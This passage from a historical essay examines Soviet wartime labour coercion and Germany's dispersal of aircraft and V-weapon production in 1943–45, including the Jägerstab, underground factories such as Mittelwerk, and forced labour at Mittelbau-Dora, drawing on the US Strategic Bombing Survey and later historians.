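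The Soviet government further reduced the reward for collaborating by threatening collaborators with death. Even if the Germans let them keep their gains, they could not expect to enjoy them. The government also penalised the families of soldiers who surrendered and, from July 1942, ordered military police to shoot men who retreated without permission. It hid bad news because expecting defeat could lead people to defect. In October 1941, crowds in Moscow rioted and looted when they wrongly believed Stalin had left.

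The model doesn't treat patriotism as a separate motive that might lead someone to serve even when stealing would bring greater rewards. Harrison accepts the historian Richard Overy's criticism that moral and political factors mattered, and agrees that they could decide the outcome when the two sides' resources were closely matched. In the model, though, they matter only by changing those rewards.

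This explanation is incomplete, because a thief also benefits if his country wins. One person's work hardly changes the chance of victory, so a selfish citizen would steal whenever he could get away with it and let others do the fighting. Something else must have kept many people at work, and a sense of duty is the obvious candidate. Goldman writes that anti-fascist propaganda became more convincing in 1942 as the Red Army uncovered German atrocities. That news made defection look more dangerous, but it also gave people a moral reason to resist. The model cannot separate the two effects.

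### Did coercion raise output?

An article on VoxEU, an economics site, suggests that coercion may have helped produce the arms needed to defeat Hitler. The argument is most plausible for labour conscription. The eastern factories needed workers within months, and higher wages would have attracted few people when there was almost nothing to buy. Even if many conscripts were unproductive or soon left, the plants could hardly have grown without them.

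Some evidence also suggests that penalties kept workers in place. Monthly turnover in the iron and steel industry fell from 6.6% just before the June 1940 decree to 1.9% at the end of that year. Combine No. 179 lost about the same share, 1.7% a month, to desertion in 1943, although conditions there were appalling. The figures are not fully comparable, since most of the earlier turnover came from dismissals. But they suggest that fear of punishment kept some workers in their jobs, so low arrest rates alone do not prove that the penalties failed. Others probably stayed because they got their food through the factory.

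Papkov argues that the tribunals made workers' lives miserable without really raising productivity. The police searches for deserters were wasteful. In the second half of 1944, more than 2,000 people took part in 22 large searches in Novosibirsk and found 1,785 deserters.

Goldman gives more weight to popular support and thinks mobilisation would have faltered without it. Haynes objects to talk of a "failure of repression" because, by Goldman and Filtzer's own estimate, the state sent 385,000 labour deserters to the Gulag. He also points out that workers in every warring country, including Nazi Germany, supported the war. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how much coercion a government needed.

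Conscription probably raised arms output, and the threat of punishment probably held some workers in place. The camps probably wasted labour, and so did many of the prosecutions. A prisoner who produced half as much as a free worker and also needed guards was a poor use of scarce labour, even leaving aside his suffering.

Britain directed labour with much less brutality. In May 1940 its government took the power to send anyone to any job. From March 1941 Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, could declare a workplace essential. Workers there then needed official permission to leave, but their employers could not freely dismiss them and had to guarantee a weekly wage and meet standards for pay and welfare. At the end of 1941 Britain began conscripting young unmarried women.

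A less coercive Soviet state could still have conscripted workers and tied them to essential plants. It could have dropped the mass prosecutions for lateness, released many more prisoners into ordinary jobs and kept deported families together. It would have found Bevin's bargain much harder to copy, because Britain had enough food to keep its workers healthy and its economy grew during the war. Soviet factory directors also had a duty to feed and house conscripted workers, but they often lacked the food and building materials to do so.

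Scarcity does not explain all the harshness, however. Soviet courts convicted more people for absence and lateness in 1945 than in 1944, and the June 1940 decree remained in use for years after the war.

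## How Germany dispersed its aircraft production in 1943 and 1944

German aircraft firms entered the war with some protection against bombing. Most of their plants were new and stood in open country across central Germany. The Air Ministry limited most buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant had several of them spread over 30 or 40 acres. Karl Frydag, who headed the main committee for airframe production, estimated that this layout was 20 to 25% less efficient than one large building, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947).

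Spare capacity and duplicate plants probably helped more than the spacing did. Most plants worked a single shift until 1944, and the Survey estimated that the industry could have built at least twice as many aircraft with its existing facilities. Several firms also built the same models, using jigs (frames that hold parts in position during assembly) checked against a master set so that one firm's parts would fit another's aircraft.

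The government was slow to go further. In 1942 the Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole industry, but the High Command disliked it because it was defensive, and industrialists thought it inefficient and costly. Dispersal in 1943 was therefore piecemeal. The government ordered it for a few critical products, such as ball bearings, and some firms acted on their own. Willy Messerschmitt, whose company designed the Me 109 fighter, believed until 1943 that bombers from Britain could not reach his main plants.

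### Big Week

Between 20 and 25 February 1944, in what became known as Big Week, American bombers with fighter escort all the way struck 23 airframe plants and three engine plants. In those six days the bombers dropped nearly the same tonnage of bombs on the aircraft industry as in the whole war up to then. Karl-Otto Saur, who was about to take charge of fighter production, later said that by 1 March bombs had damaged three quarters of the factories doing airframe and main assembly work.

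Allied intelligence officers greatly overestimated how much the raids had harmed production. They estimated that Germany built 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944, but the recorded average was 1,581. American bombers dropped about twice the tonnage on the aircraft industry in April as in February, and output still rose.

The Survey concludes that the raids failed to cripple the industry but succeeded in the short term. They wrecked hundreds of aircraft that might have opposed the Normandy landings, and the Luftwaffe lost heavily in the air battles that accompanied the raids.

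### The Jägerstab

Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement at the Air Ministry, had been losing a struggle for raw materials during the winter because Albert Speer's armaments ministry allocated them and its staff favoured the army. Milch proposed a joint emergency body, and the Jägerstab, or Fighter Staff, began work at the end of February. Milch was its first chief, but Saur replaced him within days. Saur had been one of the aircraft industry's main obstacles, since he had controlled Speer's allocations and kept the industry short of steel forgings. As chief he became its advocate, and he saw or spoke to Hitler daily.

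Saur raised the working week to 72 hours, from between 50 and 60, and from March to September the plants ran seven days a week. Employees on the longer week received three times as much meat, along with cognac, cigarettes and chocolate. Many plants added a second shift. Couriers carried urgent parts, and squads waited in Berlin to drive to any bombed plant. Saur also placed personal representatives in factories whose managers he distrusted. Managers who missed their targets risked arrest, and the staff threatened some of them with the concentration camp at Dachau.

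The Jägerstab was less successful at reducing the number of aircraft types. Saur claimed that he had cut them from 45 in February to nine by September, but the Survey found that the records did not support his claim. During 1944 the Me 109 went from five versions to ten, and the FW 190, the other main fighter, from four to eight. Standardizing offered less than Saur implied, because three basic designs already made up 74% of the year's output. Giving up bombers made a bigger difference. In August Frydag moved 20,000 workers from bomber plants to fighter production.

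Much of this labour was forced. Of the roughly 425,000 people who worked in the airframe industry in October 1944, 52% were German, 36% were foreign workers, and 12% were recorded as prisoners of war and Jews. Some of the foreigners had come to Germany voluntarily. French and Danish workers at Focke-Wulf, which designed the FW 190, had signed contracts for a year or two, but officials in Berlin later told the company to keep them after their contracts ended.

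### From 27 plants to about 300

The general order to disperse also came in February 1944. Saur planned to move the work of 27 main aircraft plants to 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Gilbert's count of 329 is close but not independent evidence, because a Professor Gilbert, almost certainly the same man, helped write the Survey's report. Between April and August 1944, engine makers split 51 plants among 249 sites.

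Companies had to find their own buildings, with some help from the government, and they turned textile mills and car barns into aircraft factories. They normally ran these factories as branches. The authorities ordered existing workers to move with the machines, so the companies did not have to train a new workforce. Before a move, the old plant often ran extra shifts to build up a stock of parts so that final assembly could continue while the machines were in transit.

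Airframes were easier to disperse than most products. Workers could build wings, tails and fuselage sections in separate places, using few heavy machines. The standard German jig was a steel frame bolted together and not fixed to the floor, so a crew could move it to another building or replace a damaged section. Most moves still reduced output temporarily.

### Focke-Wulf

Focke-Wulf began dispersing well before the general order. A field team from the Survey studied the firm in the spring of 1945, and RyanCrierie transcribed the team's report on a war-gaming forum under the title *US Strategic Bombing Survey*. The team could not reach most of the factories and relied heavily on the production manager, Hans Schubert, who took credit for most of the measures that kept the firm going.

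The firm started moving work out of Bremen in 1940. By 1943 it had four main plants in the east, each with duplicate facilities nearby, and a separate factory for jigs.

| Site | Main work | Most damaging raids |
|---|---|---|
| Marienburg, East Prussia | Final assembly | 9 October 1943: five buildings destroyed |
| Posen, Poland | Wings, tails and fuselages; final assembly | 9 April and 29 May 1944: no production until 1 August |
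| Cottbus, Brandenburg | Fuselages; final assembly | 29 May 1944: half the assembly and test facilities destroyed |
| Sorau, Brandenburg | Machined parts; final assembly | 11 April and 29 May 1944: about half the plant destroyed each time |
| Gassen, Brandenburg | All the firm's jigs | 11 April 1944: its only raid |

Each of the four assembly plants was supposed to build 125 aircraft a month, while the firm's order was for 300. On paper, the firm could lose one plant and still meet the order.

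Focke-Wulf made all its tail assemblies at one plant, in Posen. When bombers destroyed the tail shop there in May 1944, the company's other assembly plants would have run out of tails. The committee that coordinated FW 190 production prevented this by sending them tails from Arado and Fieseler, two other firms that built the same fighter under licence.

The table below gives the firm's deliveries in 1944. The figures for the first and last quarters are worked out from the shortfalls and the annual totals.

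| 1944 | Planned | Delivered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 500 | about 480 | 18 |
| April to June | 1,050 | 719 | 331 |
| July to September | 1,244 | 987 | 257 |
| October to December | about 1,330 | about 840 | 493 |
| Whole year | 4,125 | 3,026 | 1,099 |

Big Week hardly affected Focke-Wulf, but the raids of April and May reduced its deliveries to 218 in May. Deliveries then rose to 367 in August, the best month of the year, even though Posen had only just restarted. They fell again, to 233, after raids in October. In March 1945, when the railways had broken down, the firm delivered only 30 aircraft.

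The time lost after raids varied widely. Posen lost two months, while the machine shop at Sorau was running again 48 hours after an afternoon raid. A squad from Berlin reached Sorau at seven that evening, rounded up soldiers and civilians to clear the debris, and worked through the night. By eight the next morning, trucks were leaving to collect replacement machines from other firms in the district, using an inventory that Speer's ministry kept. In 1944 the firm lost 50,000 working hours to clearing debris and repairing plants, less than two hours for each of its roughly 30,000 employees, although government crews usually did the major repairs.

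Once American bombers could reach the eastern plants, Focke-Wulf needed smaller sites as well. By October 1944 German planners were dividing the industry further, and some firms had 40 or 50 shops. That month Focke-Wulf's parent and dispersed plants had a combined floor space of about 3 million square feet.

The field team thought that the Allies should have attacked Gassen again, since it was the only source of jigs and the firm had not dispersed it. Destroying Gassen would have had little effect by itself, because a plant with undamaged jigs can work for a long time without new ones, but it could have had a large effect if combined with raids on the assembly plants. Focke-Wulf's head, Kurt Tank, said in February 1944 that the firm had already lost an estimated 3 million hours of work on jigs and other tooling to Allied attacks.

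### Assembly in the forest

Messerschmitt went further than Focke-Wulf in hiding its work. It had more than a dozen plants in the woods beside the autobahns, which worked mainly on the Me 262 jet fighter. The one at Horgau, about seven miles west of Augsburg, had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them barracks, with about 25,000 square feet of floor space. Green roofs and overhanging branches hid the buildings. The plant's 845 workers assembled wings, noses and tails in two shifts. Workers at a second forest plant nearby put the aircraft together, and test pilots took off from the autobahn.

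Forest plants were cheap and quick to build. Messerschmitt built one at Gauting, with 60,000 square feet of working space, in two months for 700,000 marks. An underground plant at Kematen, planned at 45,000 square feet, cost more than 4 million marks and was still unfinished after ten months. But the forest plant lost 50 hours a month to air-raid alarms.

The Survey calls forest factories in many ways Germany's most successful form of dispersal. But there were only a few, and they opened in the last months of the war, when the Allies had given most aircraft targets a low priority, so the method was tested only briefly and under fairly easy conditions. The finished aircraft were much harder to hide than the sheds, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s parked along the autobahn.

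### Why machine tools survived

Dispersal depended on having machines to move, and bombing left most of them usable. At the Sorau machine shop, incendiaries left the building looking like a total loss but destroyed only 5% of the machinery. The head of the committee for aircraft engines reported in September 1944 that bombing had destroyed about 5% of the machine tools in his industry.

The usual American bomb weighed 500 pounds. In a steel-framed building it blew off part of the roof, dug a crater in the floor and damaged equipment within a few yards. The frame usually stayed up unless the bomb hit a girder or column. Many engine plants had several concrete storeys, and the top two floors generally stopped the bomb. Large presses and lathes were heavy, solid metal, so falling debris tended to bury them without breaking them. Crews could then dig them out, clean them and put them back into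 use.

Fire was more dangerous because it ruined motors and electrical controls, and a severe fire could destroy even the heaviest machines. Focke-Wulf first protected its tools with treated bundles of branches, which did not withstand American incendiaries. It then built brick walls between groups of machines to contain blast and fire. The raids on Posen were still heavy enough to destroy machines completely, and the firm had to order new ones.

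From the air, a burnt-out roof looked much like a destroyed factory. When Survey teams later visited the airframe plants, they rated more than 60% of the wartime estimates of equipment damage as poor. This helps explain why intelligence officers expected output to collapse.

### Ball bearings

Nearly every machine with moving parts needs bearings, and Schweinfurt made a large share of Germany's ball bearings. The Americans hoped to stop much of the arms industry by destroying the bearing plants there. They attacked Schweinfurt and Messerschmitt's plant at Regensburg on 17 August 1943 and lost 60 bombers that day. In a second raid on Schweinfurt, on 14 October, they lost another 60, about a fifth of the force.

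The raids cut bearing production heavily, but the Survey found no resulting loss of finished aircraft. Airframe and engine plants had large stocks of bearings, and bearing factories that had not been hit increased their output. Germany also bought bearings from neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer ball bearings, and the government dispersed the bearing factories.

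Schubert remembered the shortage as more serious. He told the field team that ball bearings became "a critical item" and that redesigning the FW 190's control system to use plain bearings took considerable time. Both accounts can be true, since a firm can deliver its aircraft on schedule while its engineers spend weeks solving a problem caused by bombing.

The Germans also had time to adapt. After the October losses the Americans stopped flying beyond the range of their escorts, and until January 1944 they hardly bombed aircraft targets. Schweinfurt shows that stocks, substitutes and other suppliers could keep an industry running through two heavy raids almost two months apart. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the bombers had returned every fortnight, as they later did at Leuna.

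### How much output rose

German factories built 1,315 single-engine fighters in January 1944 and 2,627 in July. They built about 2,780 in August, judging by Focke-Wulf's share of that month's total. Fighter production stayed high until October and was still 2,509 in January 1945. Production of all aircraft peaked at 4,007 in July and totalled 39,807 for 1944, compared with 25,527 in 1943.

Some writers doubt these figures. A blog post, *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015), notes that when the Survey compared deliveries with losses, it could not account for 17,000 aircraft, 8,000 of them fighters. The post suggests that Speer and Saur may have "rigged" the accounts and concludes that true output was far below 39,000. Both men had a motive to inflate the figures, because Hitler expected impossible results.

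A gap between deliveries and recorded losses is poor evidence that reported aircraft were never built, because wartime loss records are often incomplete. Inspectors had to accept each aircraft, and their office belonged to the air force's technical branch, which apparently never came under Saur. Frydag was puzzled that the number of aircraft in service hardly increased. One reason may be that Saur built new aircraft with parts that repair crews needed as spares, which raised his totals without giving the air force as many more working fighters.

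Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, find better-documented problems in the armaments index that Speer's officials compiled. The index counted aircraft that had only been repaired after minor damage, and it included production in occupied countries. Its base was early 1942, when output was unusually low, which made later growth look more impressive. Production in occupied countries added little to the fighter totals, since the main plants outside Germany and Austria built fewer than 350 fighters in 1944. Repaired aircraft could also have inflated the simple counts of aircraft produced, by an unknown amount.

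The move to smaller aircraft also makes the rise look larger. Fighters accounted for 18% of the weight of airframes built in December 1942 and 72% two years later. By the Survey's rule of thumb, the cost of an aircraft rises with its weight to the power of two thirds:

cost ratio = (weight ratio)^(2/3)

A Ju 88 bomber's airframe weighed 12,000 pounds, about 3.5 times as much as the 3,400-pound airframe of an FW 190. Judging by these weights, a Ju 88 took about as much work to build as 2.3 FW 190s, so a factory that switched from Ju 88s to FW 190s could more than double the number of aircraft it built without doing more work.

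This affects comparisons over several years more than it affects the surge of 1944. Between February and July the number of aircraft built rose by 109% and their total weight by 98%, so most of the rise in numbers was a real increase in output.

### What caused the rise

Production doubled in the five months after Saur took over, and even his enemies admitted that he did a good job. The simplest explanation is that his methods worked, but the Survey rejects the idea that they were enough on their own, because nobody can suddenly double the output of something as complicated as an aircraft unless the materials and parts are already on their way.

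The decisive orders came in August and October 1943, when the government approved much higher targets and firms began ordering materials. The autumn raids then hit mainly final assembly, so parts and unfinished aircraft piled up. The Jägerstab cleared this backlog and, in March 1944, started the build-up that the October programme had scheduled for January. In its first two months it probably also took labour from the early stages of production to finish more aircraft, which would have left fewer parts for later. But output kept rising until July, longer than a backlog could easily explain, so the priority that Saur won for new materials must have helped to sustain the increase.

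Budraß and colleagues trace the growth back further, using the annual audits of seven firms that together represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. In 1937 the government replaced cost-plus contracts, which paid firms more when they spent more, with fixed prices. In 1938 it concentrated production on a few types of aircraft. Workers then became faster as they repeated the same tasks, and later the firms added machines and people. Most of the gains in output per worker came before 1942, the year Speer became minister. The firms in the Ju 88 programme were also sharing technical knowledge before he set up committees for that purpose.

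The audits are strong evidence about contracts and costs. They contradict the Survey's belief that most aircraft makers still worked on a cost-plus basis. The Survey relied heavily on interviews with people who were defending their own records. However, most of the seven audited firms built the Ju 88, and the seven did not include Messerschmitt or Focke-Wulf, which designed the main fighters. The audits are therefore better evidence of how the industry became productive than of why fighter output doubled in the spring of 1944.

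The Survey's productivity figures also count against Saur. In the summer of 1943 the industry produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe per worker per day. In July 1944, at the height of his campaign, it produced 1.4 with a much longer working week, so output per hour must have fallen. The Jägerstab got more aircraft by using more labour and materials, much of which was diverted from making bombers and other weapons, without making the industry more efficient.

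### How many aircraft bombing prevented

The Survey estimates that bombing prevented Germany from building 18,492 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built about 53,000. It attributes roughly half the lost production to direct damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. It also estimates that the loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal.

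The estimate is the difference between what Germany planned to build and what it built, so it depends on which plan was realistic. The next table compares single-engine fighter output with two official programmes.

| Month | October 1943 programme | December 1943 programme | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 1,679 | 1,421 | 1,315 |
| July 1944 | 3,327 | 2,933 | 2,627 |
| January 1945 | 4,150 | 2,770 | 2,509 |

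Output fell between a fifth and two fifths short of the October programme, but never more than about 10% short of the December one. Hitler had lowered the fighter targets in December to make room for a four-engine bomber that Germany later cancelled, so the December targets were probably lower than the number of fighters the industry could have built.

The Survey combined targets from successive programmes, and those for late 1944 presumably included some that it elsewhere dismisses as "fantasy". Frydag told the investigators that the industry could have met the combined targets without the bombing, but he had helped to plan the programmes and so had a motive to blame the bombing rather than the plans. The figure of 18,000 is therefore probably too high, though the losses at Focke-Wulf alone suggest that the true number was in the thousands.

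## Underground factories in Germany

Dispersal made the German aircraft industry hard to bomb but awkward to run, and planners came to want large factories again, this time under rock or concrete. In February 1944, when the government issued the general order to disperse, it also set up an agency to find underground sites and prepare them for industry. Industrialists had thought mines and tunnels were poor places for manufacturing, but they accepted the move because raids and alarms were taking up so much working time. The government paid for the move.

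### Old tunnels, new tunnels and bunkers

The quickest way to move a factory underground was to use an existing space. BMW moved an aero-engine plant into a railway tunnel at Markirch, near Strasbourg, between June and September 1944, but abandoned it when the Allied armies approached. Henschel built bomber parts in an unfinished subway tunnel on the edge of Berlin.

New tunnels gave planners more choice of layout, but crews had to blast out the rock first. A concrete bunker could stand beside a railway on flat ground, but it needed huge amounts of steel and cement.

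The US Strategic Bombing Survey gives these figures for some of the main sites:

| Site | Type | Floor space (sq ft) | State at the end of the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhausen | Fuel-store tunnels | 1,200,000 | In use, still expanding |
| Neckarelz | Gypsum mine | 500,000 usable | Stopped by air attacks on local transport; power, water and storage projects unfinished |
| Tarthun | Salt mine | 200,000 | In use |
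| Kematen | Underground plant | 45,000 planned for production, 41,600 for support | 27,000 for production, none for support |
| Kaufering and Mühldorf | Concrete bunkers | About 1,000,000 each, planned | Half built, no production |

The airframe firms were using about 42 million square feet in October 1944, so even Nordhausen was small compared with the industry above ground.

### Rock, air, power and railways

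The rock had to hold up with little support. Wide halls could cave in, so most plants that opened off horizontal tunnels had narrow working spaces. Few had concrete linings to keep out dust, water and falling stone.

Factories in deep mines depended on the lift to move workers and machinery. Junkers employed about 2,400 people 1,600 feet down in a salt mine at Tarthun, where the lift was so small that shifts were continually on their way up or down. At another salt mine, Büssing, which made Daimler-Benz engines under licence, had to take its larger machines apart to get them down the shaft.

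The air in Büssing's mine was so damp that the precision machines corroded. At Tarthun, the pure salt walls absorbed moisture and the ventilation was good, so the managers had no complaints about the working space.

The Daimler-Benz plant in the gypsum mine at Neckarelz, code-named Goldfisch, had nearly every problem of an underground factory. The order to move came in spring 1944. The firm planned to move in 2,500 machine tools and 7,000 workers to make crankshafts and other parts for its main works at Genshagen, south of Berlin. But the entrance was 100 feet up a hillside, on a primitive road. Builders brought a railway spur halfway up, but the lift for the rest of the climb was not ready until the beginning of 1945.

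The mine drew its power from the local network, which failed when bombs hit nearby power stations. The managers often left the tunnel entrances open to get enough air, and the cold draughts made many workers ill. Loose rock killed people and damaged machines. On 23 March 1945 heavy bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the power cables, the main waterworks, the access road and the railway, but only a few rocks fell inside the mine.

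After a raid in July 1944, output at Genshagen never fell below 40% of its earlier peak, but it recovered only to 70% of the pre-raid rate once the machine shop had moved into the mine. Henschel's works at Kassel, which built the same engine, dispersed after being bombed and in December was producing as fast as it ever had. The comparison is rough because the damage at the two plants may have differed. Still, the Daimler-Benz managers concluded that an underground plant without its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line was "a hopeless undertaking".

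### From Peenemünde to Mittelwerk

The largest underground factory to reach full production made missiles. Germany was developing the V-2 rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. It weighed 13 tons and could carry a one-ton warhead about 210 miles. After British bombers raided Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943, Hitler, Speer and SS head Heinrich Himmler decided to move rocket production underground. The SS ran the concentration camps, and its head of construction, Hans Kammler, helped lead the move.

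The V-2 factory went into tunnels in the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany. The army had been using them since 1936, and by mid-1943 they were the country's largest fuel and oil depot, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp*. Speer's ministry formed a state company, Mittelwerk, to run the factory. Machinery came from Peenemünde and from two unfinished V-2 plants at Friedrichshafen and Wiener Neustadt, so the move underground concentrated all rocket assembly on one site, except for a small pilot plant.

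The first 107 prisoners arrived from the Buchenwald concentration camp on 28 August, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* dates the first V-2 assembly there to late December, about four months later. According to the Survey, the plant was ready for full-time production the following August, about a year after the prisoners arrived.

One of the two main tunnels did not yet reach the far side of the hill, so the Survey can't be right that the tunnels needed only minor changes. Prisoners blasted through the remaining rock during the winter. Even so, most of the digging had been done before Germany needed a rocket factory, and a new tunnel of this size could not have opened in four months.

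The finished plant was laid out like a ladder. Two main tunnels, each about 5,700 feet long, 35 feet wide and 25 feet high, ran through the hill, and nearly fifty smaller cross-tunnels connected them. Workers made parts in the cross-tunnels and brought them to the assembly line in a main tunnel. Railway tracks ran inside, so crews could load finished missiles out of sight. Metal ducts supplied air at a controlled temperature.

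In late spring 1944 Junkers took over 40% of the tunnel area to make aircraft engines, including the jet engine for the Me 262. That summer Mittelwerk also began building the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft.

### Output of V-2s and V-1s

There are two series of V-2 production figures, one from the records of Speer's ministry and one that Georg Rickhey, Mittelwerk's director, estimated after the war. Rickhey's series includes 515 rockets from the pilot plant at Peenemünde.

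| Period | Ministry records | Rickhey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to August 1944 | 1,626 | 1,855 |
| September 1944 | 601 | 515 |
| October 1944 | 650 | 665 |
| November 1944 | 650 | 765 |
| December 1944 | 618 | 865 |
| January 1945 | 700 | 750 |
| February 1945 | 616 | 800 |
| March 1945 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 5,951 | 6,915 |

The ministry's figures are probably more reliable. They agree with the Holocaust Memorial Museum's range of 600 to 700 a month from September, and the Survey suspected that Rickhey's numbers for 1945 were planned rather than actual output. By either set of figures, the plant never reached its target of 900 a month, let alone the 2,000 Hitler had ordered in July 1943.

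Problems with the rocket, rather than the tunnels, caused much of the delay. About 80% of the V-2s fired in early 1944 burst in the air. In June Hitler cut production to 156 a month until engineers solved the problem.

Rickhey estimated that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of work and the thousandth 7,500, a fall of about a fifth with each doubling of the number built. If he was roughly right, the plant got faster with practice even though it was in tunnels.

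V-1 production could also continue in a strong building above ground. American bombers attacked the Volkswagen plant at Fallersleben, where most early V-1s came from, four times between April and August 1944. Its reinforced concrete frame withstood the bombs, and work continued on the ground floor. The raids damaged the presses, but Volkswagen used similar ones at another plant and lost no finished V-1s. It went on assembling them until February 1945, although the Air Ministry had by then moved most of the work to Mittelwerk.

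### The prisoners of Mittelbau-Dora

A great many prisoners died converting the Kohnstein tunnels. Kammler put off building a camp outside because it would have taken labour from the tunnels, so the men slept underground, next to the blasting. Some did not see daylight for months. They worked twelve-hour days with little water, and their only toilets were oil barrels cut in half. By the end of January 1944 the camp, called Dora, had 12,682 registered prisoners, and at least 8,000 of them still lived in the tunnels.

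Registered deaths at Dora rose from five in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. Almost 2,900 prisoners died there between October and March, according to *KZ Gedenkstätte Mittelbau Dora*, an entry in an online guide to memorial museums. The SS sent another 3,000 who were very ill or dying to the camps at Majdanek and Bergen-Belsen. The Holocaust Memorial Museum counts these men among the dead, which brings the toll by early April 1944 to nearly 6,000, about the same as the number of V-2s Germany built.

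Conditions at Dora improved after the survivors moved to barracks and production started, but by then the SS was opening new camps for other tunnels nearby. Dora became the centre of a separate concentration camp, Mittelbau, with about 40 subcamps.

From spring 1944, only a minority of the camp's prisoners assembled the rockets it is famous for, as Wagner (2015) shows in *Produktion des Todes*, the standard history. Most worked on building sites, mainly for underground aircraft factories. In March 1945 the system held about 40,000 prisoners, of whom perhaps 6,000 worked in production. The SS regarded builders as replaceable and treated them worse than the prisoners at the machines, whom the company had spent time training.

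The Mittelbau-Dora Concentration Camp Memorial's *History of the concentration camp* estimates that about 60,000 people were deported to the Mittelbau camps and that at least 20,000 of them died. The memorial's book of the dead documents 11,089 deaths individually. The gap is not surprising, because trains from Auschwitz and Gross-Rosen brought many dead whom nobody registered, and Wagner estimates that more than 8,000 prisoners died when the SS cleared the camps in April 1945.

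The tunnels did not protect people who lived outside them. British raids on Nordhausen on 3 and 4 April 1945 killed up to 1,500 sick prisoners whom the SS had left in a former air force barracks.

### Tunnels for the Me 262

Messerschmitt planned to build its Me 262 jet fighter entirely underground, in converted mines at Kahla and Kamsdorf, near Weimar. The Survey calls this the largest underground production complex in Germany. Crews had installed all the tools. Production was due to begin in March 1945 and reach 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of the year, but it had barely started when the war ended.

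The target was unrealistic even without the Allied advance. Each Me 262 needed two engines, so Kahla would have used 2,000 a month. Junkers built about 6,000 of these engines in the whole war, enough for three months of planned production, and only half of them went to Messerschmitt.

Bergkristall, a set of tunnels that prisoners from the Gusen camp in Austria dug for the same aircraft, got further and made fuselages in large numbers, but the wings and engines had to come from elsewhere. The wooden sheds in the forests were assembling complete jets while Kahla was still installing its tools.

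The new tunnels around Nordhausen achieved even less. In April and May 1944 the SS opened two large camps to supply labour for them, but the Holocaust Memorial Museum finds that the Mittelbau complex produced very few weapons apart from the V-1 and V-2. That finding leaves out the Junkers engines, but these, like the V-weapons, were made in the old fuel-store tunnels.

### The bunker at Mühldorf

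The High Command finally turned to bunkers because dispersed and underground plants had proved so difficult to run. The bunker at Mühldorf, in Bavaria, was to be a concrete dome 80 feet high, with three or four storeys inside and walls and roof 20 to 30 feet thick. Its curved shape was meant to deflect bombs.

The roof alone would have needed at least 5 million cubic feet of concrete, even with the floor space divided equally among four storeys. Steel and cement ran short in the last months of the war, and Mühldorf was only about half finished when the war ended. A similar bunker at Kaufering was also about half finished, and three more were only planned.

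### What forced labour contributed

The SS used large numbers of prisoners for digging when Germany had few other workers to spare. Without the prisoners, Mittelwerk would have opened later, and most of the new tunnels would probably never have been started.

Engineering made Mittelwerk a workable factory by providing a dry, ventilated space, railway tracks to the assembly line and a sensible order of work. None of these required concentration camp labour. Junkers used almost no camp prisoners in its part of the tunnels, though it did use foreign civilians as forced labour.

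The brutality probably slowed production. Men dying of exhaustion could not dig much, and the first rockets were few and of poor quality. To get better work, Mittelwerk supplied shoes and paid bonuses in canteen vouchers. In June 1944 its directors ordered German employees to stop beating and stabbing prisoners.

### Was it worth going underground?

Rock protected Mittelwerk's machines from bombs, but the factory still depended on parts and power from outside the hill. Its planners wanted three suppliers for each part made elsewhere, so that any two could meet the whole need. The V-2's fuel pump, however, came only from Jenbach in Austria, a bottleneck that Allied intelligence never discovered. Power came from two stations about ten miles away, which the Allies did not bomb. The Survey judged the factory almost invulnerable, but the Allies never tested this by attacking it directly.

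Messerschmitt's underground plant at Kematen cost about thirteen times as much per square foot of usable working space as its forest factory at Gauting. Kematen lost no time to air raids, while alarms at Gauting took up about a sixth of a 72-hour week. But Gauting had opened after only two months.

Kematen was still unfinished after ten months. Even if it had opened then and been the same size as Gauting, Gauting would already have done the equivalent of nearly seven months of uninterrupted work. Kematen would have gained only a sixth of a month's work on Gauting each month, so it would have needed more than three years to catch up.

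The comparison would change completely if the enemy found the forest factory. A tunnel is most useful to a government that starts digging years before it needs the space. Germany had tunnels ready at Nordhausen only because it had earlier wanted somewhere to store fuel.

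## What dispersal cost in transport, coordination and quality

The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that dispersal and the inefficient working that followed reduced German aircraft production by roughly 9,000 planes between July 1943 and December 1944. That figure is probably too high, but firms and officials described in some detail what caused the lost production.

### Moving and retooling

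Factories could not use their machines while moving them. Junkers said that dispersing its operations cost about 50 million marks, enough to build some seventy forest plants like Messerschmitt's at Gauting. Moving engine production into the Nordhausen tunnels also set it back by three months.

A move does less harm if the factory is about to change models anyway. Milch claimed that Junkers had moved its new engine, the Jumo 213, out of its main factories before they were effectively raided. According to a web article, *Bf 109s in Wiener Neustadt Airplane factory* (2022), the bombs therefore hit only the older Jumo 211, which was being phased out and was in ample reserve. Milch had run aircraft procurement, so he had a motive to present the move as well timed. But the Jumo 213 was one of the engines that went into the tunnels, so the three lost months may have resulted from the effort to protect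 it.

Every new site needed its own jigs, and toolmakers were already busy replacing those that bombs had wrecked. The Survey calls this a critical bottleneck and suggests that it partly explains why aircraft output fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944. Officials tried and failed to get toolmakers back from the armed forces. The jigs also became harder to keep accurate, because plants had to send their master jigs away for regular checks and transport was getting worse.

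### More people and parts for each aircraft

Frydag, the head of the airframe committee, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, including people to move materials, inspect parts and chase late deliveries. If that was true of all 356,000 people in the airframe firms' own plants in October 1944, about 59,000 of them were needed only because of dispersal, and output per worker was about a sixth lower than it would have been without it. The Survey's figure of 9,000 aircraft implies a similar loss of about a seventh. The two estimates may not be independent, though, since Frydag was one of the Survey's main witnesses.

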